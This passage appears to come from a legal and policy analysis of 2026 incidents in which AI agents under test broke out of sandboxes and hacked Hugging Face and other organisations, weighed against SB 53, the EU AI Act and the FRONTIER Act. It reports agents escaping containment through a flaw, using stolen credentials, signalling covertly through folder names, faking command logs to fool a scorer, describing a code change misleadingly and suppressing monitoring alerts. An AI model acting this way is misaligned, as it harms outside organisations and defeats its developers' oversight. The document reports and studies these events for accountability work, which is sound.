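Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. This fits the sequence of events better than the explanation that they wanted an answer key. The agents could already generate the flags, and many were convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of little use. Records of other test runs might have shown them how to make a flag look honestly earned. Wijk and colleagues had also read the agents' messages and reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from the agents' actions. Still, the private benchmark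 files the agents downloaded could have served either purpose.

According to both accounts, the agents did not set out to hurt Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. One used stolen credentials to propose the change to Hugging Face's source code and wrote a misleading description that made it sound harmless. Agents faked the record of a command in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were small trials of a trick meant for the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues saw no case where an agent said it aimed to fool people.

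### The other intrusions

The alert of 19 July came from a separate series of attacks on OpenAI's own systems, partly by agents running on another internal model. The agents found signing keys that earlier agents had left on the package server and made themselves administrators again. Agents also read 956 secrets from a cloud store and may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet. The first alert came at 12:03 UTC. An agent solved its assigned hacking task at 17:34, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37.

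**Hugging Face accounts in May.** During a training run on 26 May, agents used exposed logins to create a repository on Hugging Face and a small program that relayed their web traffic. OpenAI found no link between this incident and the July attack.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

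AI agents went beyond their limits in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, and the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions. OpenAI later said this incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

The Harvard Gazette's figure of hundreds of corporate and government systems breached in 2026 is much larger than the number of victims in these cases. One victim can have many affected systems, which may explain part of the difference.

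### Applying the definition

The table applies the three conduct tests from the state laws, and then the test of size, to the intrusions. The entries for Anthropic and AISI are more tentative than those for OpenAI, whose report describes the events almost minute by minute.

| Case | Cyberattack or listed crime | No meaningful human oversight | Evasion of control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
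|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Cyberattack, possibly theft | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's own systems, July | Probably a cyberattack | Probably, at least until staff stepped in | Yes | No sign of it |
| Hugging Face accounts, May | Probably a minor cyberattack | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | Cyberattack | Probably | Doubtful | No sign of it |
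| AISI's test | Depends on the action | Unclear | Unclear | No sign of it |

#### Hugging Face

The agents accessed computers without permission, took information and ran their own commands, all of which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits. Their actions would also meet the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition of a cyberattack, because the agents took control of systems and copied protected data.

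Merriam-Webster's definition is harder to satisfy because it requires a harmful purpose, and the agents' purpose was to pass a test. A literal reading would imply that 700 agents breaking into a company was not a cyberattack, which is a good reason to reject that reading.

Whether the agents' conduct also amounts to theft is less clear, because Hugging Face still has the source code that they copied.

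OpenAI's staff did not know about the attack while it was happening, so they could not use their authority to stop the test. Staff had examined the June alert and replaced the server in July, but both interventions dealt with earlier activity, before anyone had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI might still cite them as oversight. Hugging Face's human defenders also intervened, but if a victim's resistance counted as oversight, no attack that anyone fought off could be autonomous.

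The evasion clause also applies. OpenAI had built the sandbox to keep agents off the internet, and the agents used a previously unknown flaw to get out. OpenAI could still have ended the runs if it had known what was happening, but an agent can evade one form of control while remaining subject to another.

OpenAI described the internal research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It has not published how much computing it used to train the model, but the amount was very likely above the laws' threshold. The definition applies even though OpenAI never intended to release the model.

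#### The remaining cases

An attack on the developer's own systems can count too, since the definition does not exclude the developer's property. The agents were allowed to use OpenAI's package server but not to become its administrators. Whether staff meaningfully oversaw the agents is harder to determine. Most of the serious steps on 19 July took place in the five and a half hours between the first alert and the decision to stop the test. During that time, staff had a warning but did not yet understand it, so their oversight of those steps was probably not meaningful.

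In May, the agents reached Hugging Face through a web connection that OpenAI had provided. They misused other people's logins, but calling that an escape would be an exaggeration.

The same doubt applies to Anthropic's models, because a model that goes online may not have evaded anything if a misconfigured test left internet access open. The autonomous-conduct clause can apply either way, because the agent still broke into a company, even if it used a connection left open by mistake.

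AISI's 19 actions need to be judged one at a time, because an agent can exceed the limits of a test without attacking anything, for example by emailing a stranger.

#### The size of the harm

None of these intrusions is known to have killed or seriously injured anyone. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. Neither company has published a total cost, but a hypothetical total of $50 million would be 5 percent of the statutory threshold.

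The conduct and the lack of oversight therefore match the definition in the best-documented case, and probably in most of the others, but the harm falls far short of it. Under the definition, a small loss doesn't rule out a catastrophic risk. The developers' reporting duties are a separate matter.

### The risk that was run

Because the definition concerns risk, the relevant question is what could have happened between 8 and 20 July.

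By then, another escape by agents was foreseeable. Agents had reached the internet in May, taken over the package server in June and crashed it on 4 July. It is less obvious that OpenAI should have foreseen a loss of more than $1 billion.

Such a loss would most plausibly come through Hugging Face's users, because companies download models and software from the platform and run them on their own machines. NotPetya spread in a similar way, through a software update that its victims trusted. The agents at Hugging Face held credentials to source code and cloud systems, and they proposed a change to the code. But they would also have needed to get harmful code accepted and distributed, and they had no reason to try.

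The agents might not have needed a destructive goal to cause damage. They knocked out OpenAI's package server merely by overloading it. Some deliberately tried to take down their own target machines, hoping to get easier ones. Their coordinator also sent others to look inside Hugging Face for a way to reset the target machines. They found none, but in a similar search an agent could reset something that a business depends on.

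Whether the agents would have stopped at that point matters a great deal. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should ask whether an agent would have behaved more harmfully in other circumstances. The agreement with OpenAI excluded that question from the team's investigation, so there is little evidence on it. The agents' readiness to ignore the limits of their task is worrying. Carreira's impression that they were cautious is somewhat reassuring, but agents that avoid breaking things to stay unnoticed might behave differently once they have what they need.

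The absence of a catastrophic intrusion so far is fairly weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose each of ten similar intrusions had the same independent chance, *p*, of passing the threshold for catastrophe. The probability that none would pass it is (1 − *p*)^10, which is still 5 percent when *p* is about 26 percent. Ten harmless intrusions alone therefore could not rule out a risk of one in four per intrusion. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 harmless intrusions.

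The true chance of such a large loss from an attack like the one on Hugging Face is surely much lower than one in four, because the agents were trying to get information rather than destroy anything. But even a very small chance could still be material, and a developer that didn't know for 12 days that its agents were on the internet would find it hard to show that the chance was negligible.

One member of the METR and Redwood team, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The description of it as a major warning shot is well supported, but the claim that it might be the last is a forecast about how quickly agents will become more capable and better at hiding, which can't be established from a single incident.

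### Autonomous attacks or human mistakes

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the AI "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". The record largely supports this. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and the instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw. The agents found the route out, the logins and the way into the servers without human help. In its summary, OpenAI called their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

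People created the conditions for these intrusions. OpenAI switched off the filters, gave agents tasks that could not be solved and let thousands of them share a server. It had also unintentionally rewarded similar behaviour in training. In one exercise, an agent meant to recreate a hidden program broke into where the program was stored, copied it and received a reward. Staff then let the June run continue and restarted the tests three days after the server crashed.

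OpenAI's later experiments support this explanation. When it gave models the instructions and software setup that customers get, their tendency to attack outside systems in ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. A separate AI reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. However, the tests were preliminary, and OpenAI had the most to gain from the result. A lower rate also offers less protection when agents can share what they find, since one successful agent showed hundreds of others how to get in.

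The attack on Hugging Face resulted from both OpenAI's mistakes and the agents' willingness to attack an outside company. Without the impossible tasks, most of the agents on the message board would have had little reason to be there, since 93 percent of the tasks they discussed came from the 198 that no model had solved. But if the agents had been unwilling to attack an outside company, the same mistakes would only have led to a lot of failed tests. In Anthropic's three breaches, where the tests were misconfigured, human error probably explains more of how the models reached the outside world, but it doesn't explain why they attacked what they found there.

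Schneier asked how the Hugging Face breach differed from the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped, and why OpenAI wasn't facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One difference is that Morris intended the unauthorized access, while OpenAI told its agents to hack only inside a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

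Under the state definition, a court could accept both explanations, because the lack of human oversight concerns the model's conduct, while the requirement that the developer "materially contribute" concerns the company's. A developer that blames a misconfigured test has explained how it contributed to the harm but has not shown that a human was overseeing the attack.

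## When an incident falls below the threshold

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but California officials said OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Snow was right about three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, but it is much less clear whether he was right about the fourth.

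### The four kinds of incident

The attack injured nobody, so it did not meet the definition of a weight-theft or loss-of-control incident. It also caused no known loss close to $1 billion, so it did not count as a catastrophic risk that materialized.

The only remaining kind of incident that might apply is deception of the developer, which requires neither injury nor damage. People often forget this kind. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing, describes the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damages, so legislators who relied on it would not have known that deception is also covered.

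Such an incident must involve deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, occur outside a test designed to elicit the deception, and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The table applies the first condition to what the agents did in July.

| What the agents did | Deceptive? | Against OpenAI? | To subvert controls or monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a flaw in the package server to reach the internet | Doubtful, since a break-in needs no pretence | Yes | Yes |
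| Passed messages through folder names | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, the separation between agents |
| Faked the record of a command in at least 96 transcripts | Yes | Yes, its automated scorer | Arguable |
| Wrote a misleading description of a change to Hugging Face's code | Yes | No | No |
| Used leftover signing keys to become administrators, in the separate attack on OpenAI's own systems | Arguable, since they passed as authorized users | Yes | Yes |

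The faked records are the best candidate. The agents expected the scorer to check their logs for cheating, which is a form of monitoring, though OpenAI could reply that a scorer only grades work. A better reply is that the fakes were small trials and that no agent is known to have said it wanted to fool a person.

The law's exclusion for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI. It applies only to deception incidents, and only if the developer designed the test to elicit deception. ExploitGym tests hacking, so an agent that fakes its own log is engaging in deception the test wasn't designed to elicit. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

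The last condition is the hardest to judge, because the law doesn't specify what the risk must have increased from. The natural baseline is what the developer believed before the incident. Against that baseline, one can argue that the risk increased, because OpenAI learned that hundreds of its agents would join an attack on an outside company and that some would tamper with their own records, which developers depend on to catch more dangerous conduct. The opposing argument is that 96 harmless trials barely change the chance of a billion-dollar loss. A court could accept either argument, so a cautious developer would have filed a report.

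Snow gave his opinion 16 days before OpenAI and the team from METR and Redwood published their accounts, which contain most of the evidence about the faked records. Mission Local's September article does not mention any later reassessment by his office.

A later incident may be a clearer case. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This happened during ordinary use, not a test, and the target was the developer's own monitoring. Whether the incident was reportable would depend on whether the agents had concealed their actions and how much the risk had grown.

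### Whether the companies told the state

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed a report with the Office of Emergency Services. The reports are not public, and the state's annual summaries will leave out names. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, but the spokesperson did not name them.

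OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August. Six days later, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked the two companies about SB 53 at the hearing. John Lindsay, who leads strategic security engagement at OpenAI, answered that he couldn't yet give "a categorical legal or policy classification" of the incident, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He said he was not a policy expert and offered to follow up after the investigation. OpenAI may have concluded that it had nothing to report, so his answer doesn't show that the company missed a deadline.

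Lindsay added that loss of control depends partly on whether a model is pursuing the objective it was given. By that measure, agents that hack a company to improve their test scores might still be under control. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase "loss of human control" for a similar reason, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She thought people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, which determines what a model gets credit for in training. If she is right, the agents' conduct was a design failure, and that would do little to excuse the company that designed them.

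Anthropic had even less reason to report. Kyla Guru, its cyber threats policy manager, told the hearing that the company found its three breaches by reviewing about 141,000 test logs. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but an outside contractor had left the connection open. The companies Claude broke into had names very similar to those of the fictional targets. Guru said Claude believed it was still in the exercise, and nothing she described suggests that it deceived Anthropic.

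Guru also said that one of the models was not a frontier model. If she was using SB 53's definition, the law's incident rules would not have covered that model even if it had injured someone. She suggested that legislators reconsider how much training computation should bring a model under the law.

Bauer-Kahan said that the law left "gaping holes" in the information the state receives, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, had predicted the compliance problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It pointed out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Governor's Office (2025), so Hugging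 Face could have filed a report itself.

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because the bill required reporting of some incidents in which nobody was hurt. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who opposed the bill in a letter to Newsom, said they had no regrets. Khanna still wants federal regulation instead.

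### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could act without an incident report. He announced an investigation in September 2026, and in October his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information. The California Department of Justice said the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models.

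Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

The complaint makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026):

- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and that it allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation.
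- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance is a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger of unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of such testing.

Besides Hugging Face, the complaint cites alleged incidents involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, from which agents allegedly took non-public data in June. It also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours.

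Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint states that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly reported about a third of them. The 80 incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, since they might include cases where an agent reached the internet and did nothing there.

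Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance, return any money or property it acquired through unfair competition and give up the profits from it. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that the state wants OpenAI to set up monitoring and secure testing environments.

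If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. That is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Misleading statements could push the total much higher because courts may count each communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

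OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

### Why the state used older laws

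Press accounts of the 31-page complaint mention no claim under SB 53. In principle, the state could use a violation of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but the accounts don't mention that either.

Attorney General Bonta hasn't publicly explained the choice, but he probably had three reasons. SB 53 does not prohibit careless testing. He would have had to contradict the state office that receives critical safety incident reports if he argued that OpenAI had failed to report one. SB 53 also provides for penalties but not for what Bonta mainly wants, a court order to change how a company runs its tests.

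The older Unfair Competition Law is also easier to use against misleading statements. The state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public. SB 53 bans misleading statements only if they are about catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework, and it has a good-faith exception.

Under SB 53, a company can also be held to its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law in this way with its recent model releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group says OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so. This accusation is also untested, and it concerns missing documents rather than the break-in.

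The nuisance claim's weakness is that the attack harmed one company and perhaps a few others, but has not yet harmed a considerable number of people. Bonta therefore has to rely on the danger to everyone else. California courts have accepted nuisance claims about widespread hazards before, including in a 2017 decision against former makers of lead paint, but that paint was already in many thousands of homes. OpenAI can also argue that it has replaced the testing environment, which would leave the court with little to correct, although the alleged escape of 20 September makes that harder to argue.

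### Recklessness under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign government had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, it would probably have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). He expected the US would respond with an indictment or sanctions. However, the comparison assumes an attacker who meant to break in.

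The most promising offence for a case against OpenAI is accessing a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage. There is a decent argument that the company was reckless, because it restarted the tests even though it knew that agents had broken into one of its servers.

Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional, and nobody at OpenAI intended any agent to enter Hugging Face. A prosecutor could argue that the agents' intent counts as the company's, as an employee's often does, but courts have not settled whether software can have the required intent. Showing that staff ignored warnings would not be enough either. American courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, but they distinguish that from failing to investigate.

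Victims can also sue for compensation under the CFAA, but Congress excluded claims for negligent software design, and OpenAI would surely argue that the exclusion covers any such suit. Hugging Face has shown no interest in suing.

### Negligence

Negligence does not require intent. The victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused damage that the law compensates. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 opinion, reasonable care requires a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability *P* of the harm multiplied by the size *L* of the loss.

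Suppose a developer could isolate its test network for $2 million, and without isolation there is a 10 percent chance of a breach costing $50 million. The expected loss is 0.1 × $50 million, or $5 million, which is more than the cost of isolation, so the developer should pay for it. The weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face attack would make it difficult for OpenAI to argue that *P*, the probability of a breach, was tiny. Bonta called the incident "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

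Pusateri's statement that every major lab has the same problem would be only a partial defence, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for sailing without working radios, although most other owners didn't supply them either.

The main obstacle to a negligence claim is that courts generally don't award compensation for purely financial losses between strangers. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover income they had lost when residents moved away, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' property. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its machines and data, but its customers would find it harder to claim for the days they spent checking whether they were affected. OpenAI could also point to the two flaws in Hugging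 Face's dataset software that let the agents in, and ask the court to reduce any award.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who stores explosives in a city usually has to pay for the damage if the explosives go off, no matter how careful that person was. Courts impose this strict liability on uncommon activities that stay highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Testing a powerful hacking agent with its filters off is certainly uncommon. The developer also chooses to create the danger, and the victim may never have heard of the test.

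The best argument against strict liability is that care would have prevented the attack. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical by rail, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. OpenAI could have sealed off the package server, removed the impossible tasks and paid attention to the alerts. Evidence that it could have taken these precautions would help a victim who sued for negligence, but it undermines a strict liability claim. Courts also tend to reserve strict liability for physical harm.

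A developer could weaken its own defence by claiming that nobody can reliably contain these models. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told KQED in July that OpenAI seemed to be saying it didn't know how to stop another attack. If that were true, the comparison with explosives would fit much better, and there would be a strong case for not running the tests at all.

A Florida case may be the first to test some of these theories. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users, so a ruling might have little bearing on agents that attack strangers.

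Legislators could have settled the question of liability. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that sponsors in both states originally proposed liability provisions, but late amendments removed them. Tech Policy Press' *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (2025) criticized the working group Newsom convened after his veto for not substantively considering liability, and predicted that liability legislation would stall until at least 2026.

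### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

In September 2026, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by 16 November. He asked how to expand reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and how to require outside evaluators and an emergency "kill switch", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. Some of these measures had been in the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

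He released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four experts had advised on it: Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Jason Goldman and Gillian Hadfield. Its recommendations include the following, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*:

- Companies would report more kinds of incidents and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical ones.
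- Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.
- State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.
- Independent auditors would need a state licence, and the state might assign them to companies.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

The last item would partly reverse a concession from 2025. According to the California Assembly's final analysis of SB 53, late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

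None of this becomes law unless the legislature passes it, and legislators could propose new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work quickly with them to enact "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". The governor's summary, which Random Lengths News published, also includes a proposal for a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

Neither that summary nor the press coverage mentions any change to the definition of catastrophic risk. The proposal appears to change what companies must report but not what they must assess. If so, a company would have to tell the state about a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but its published framework could still leave out the risk of break-ins too small to count as catastrophic.

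The shorter deadline would have made little difference in July. OpenAI announced its agents' role in the attack the day after discovering it. The long delay came earlier, when the company couldn't report that its agents were on the internet because it hadn't noticed. The emergency shutdown power wouldn't have helped either, since OpenAI stopped the tests without an order once it understood what was happening. A duty to report the June break-in to OpenAI's own server might have helped more, if it had led someone outside the company to question the restart on 7 July.

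A proposal from OpenAI addresses the delay by having SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face. But if the same wording defined a serious incident, it would leave out attacks on the developer's own systems, such as the break-in that preceded the Hugging Face attack in June.

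### How low the threshold should be

Lowering the threshold would give California information about near misses while there is still time to act on them. If the state had counted only incidents that caused serious harm, it would have learned very little from 2026. Aviation regulators have collected reports of near misses for decades. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, most about events in which nobody was hurt.

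But a threshold can also be too low. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work, a rule requiring a report for every seriously unwanted action would have produced more than 600 reports per million tasks. A small state office would not read them all, and a serious report could go unnoticed among hundreds about misused passwords. Company staff would also spend time on forms that they could have spent fixing sandboxes.

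Reporting can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic searched its old logs voluntarily and found three previously unknown breaches. OpenAI gave investigators a count of more than 80 incidents, and the attorney general included a version of that figure in his public statement about the suit. Another company might conclude that it is safer not to look for incidents. The aviation system deals with this by keeping reports confidential and giving many of the people who file them some protection from penalties. California's incident reports aren't public either, but a developer that files one gets no protection from penalties.

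A moderately lower threshold seems likely to add little reporting work. Even if all 80 incidents had happened in one year, OpenAI would have filed about three reports every two weeks. A narrower rule could cover any case in which an agent enters an outsider's computer system without permission and without a human directing it, whatever the damage. It would have applied to the Hugging Face incidents in May and July and to Anthropic's three breaches, as long as it did not depend on how much computation went into training the model. Companies could report lesser escapes in the confidential summaries they already send about every three months.

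Such a rule would miss agents that tamper with their developer's monitoring without leaving its systems. The deception category is meant to cover them, and legislators could make it easier to apply by dropping the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk". The state would then receive some reports of trivial deception, but developers would no longer have to decide whether 96 faked records make a billion-dollar loss more likely.

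## How the European Union and Congress describe the same danger

A developer that sells one model in both California and Europe has to assess it against two definitions of the danger. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", which has no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage and applies whether or not a human directs the model. The leading bill in Congress keeps the American thresholds for deaths and damage, along with most of the autonomous-conduct clause, and would also let the government stop a model.

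### Systemic risk in the European Union

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale, for instance through products that other companies build on a model. The act presumes that a model is capable enough to meet this definition if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

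Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The act gives little detail on how to do this. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and which companies can choose to sign.

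According to CSET, signing the Code creates a presumption that a company complies with the AI Act. But the Code's opening objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a company could follow the Code and still lose a dispute with the Commission.

The Code begins with broad types of risk, from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. It then names four risks that need particular attention, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. One is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another is harmful manipulation of people. The other two overlap with the autonomous-conduct and evasion clauses:

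- **Cyber offence** is the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. It includes making such attacks much easier for malicious people or making their attacks much more damaging, for example by automating the search for security flaws.
- **Loss of control** is the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Cyber offence therefore covers help given to human attackers. A signatory has to consider attacks like the GTG-1002 campaign, in which operators approved each main stage of Claude's work, but the state definition probably leaves that campaign out. Loss of control is also broader than the evasion clause, because it would include a model whose off switch is broken.

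Under the Code, human oversight is one of many factors that affect the size of a risk. A signatory would rate an agent that works alone for a week as more dangerous than the same agent under close supervision, but it would still have to assess the supervised agent.

Signatories to the Code must write scenarios for each systemic risk, estimate how serious the risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. They then decide whether to continue developing, selling or using the model. Because signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, the Code shares some of the weakness of the state laws, which let companies draft the commitments they must keep.

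The Code gives companies less freedom in how they assess risk. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer in California can instead argue that a risk is not "material".

The penalties differ even more. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the AI Act. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

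### Serious incidents

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough, and the word "indirectly" covers an attack in which a human used the system as a tool. The act sets no monetary threshold for serious harm to property. A loss of $50 million would surely count, although it is far below the American threshold.

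Providers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to the law firm BCLP. The firm attributes both deadlines to the AI Act, but the act's list of serious incidents does not mention cybersecurity breaches. That category comes from the Code, so a company that hasn't signed it could argue that it need not report a break-in that caused no serious harm.

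The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify as a serious cybersecurity breach. A five-day reporting deadline, counted from the day OpenAI's staff linked the attack to the company's agents, would have fallen on 25 July 2026. A California report would have been due ten days later if the attack had met that state's threshold.

OpenAI might still have owed Europe no report because most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Signatories to the Code are expected to track incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but OpenAI could reply that the Code doesn't cover a model it never meant to sell. California's definition avoids this problem because it covers risks from a model's "development" and "use"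 as well as its deployment.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill copies much of the state definition, including the 50-person and $1 billion figures and the single-incident rule, but changes several parts.

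| | State laws | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Assistance "that is not publicly available" with any of these or a "cyber weapon" |
| Cyberattacks and the four crimes | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | No meaningful human oversight or intervention |
| Loss of control | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Reportable without any injury |
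| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency order by the Secretary of Commerce |

Dropping "supervision" probably changes little, since a person who supervises an agent also oversees it. Adding "cyber weapon" matters much more. The weapons item applies even when a human is in charge, so the addition would partly close the gap for human-directed attacks.

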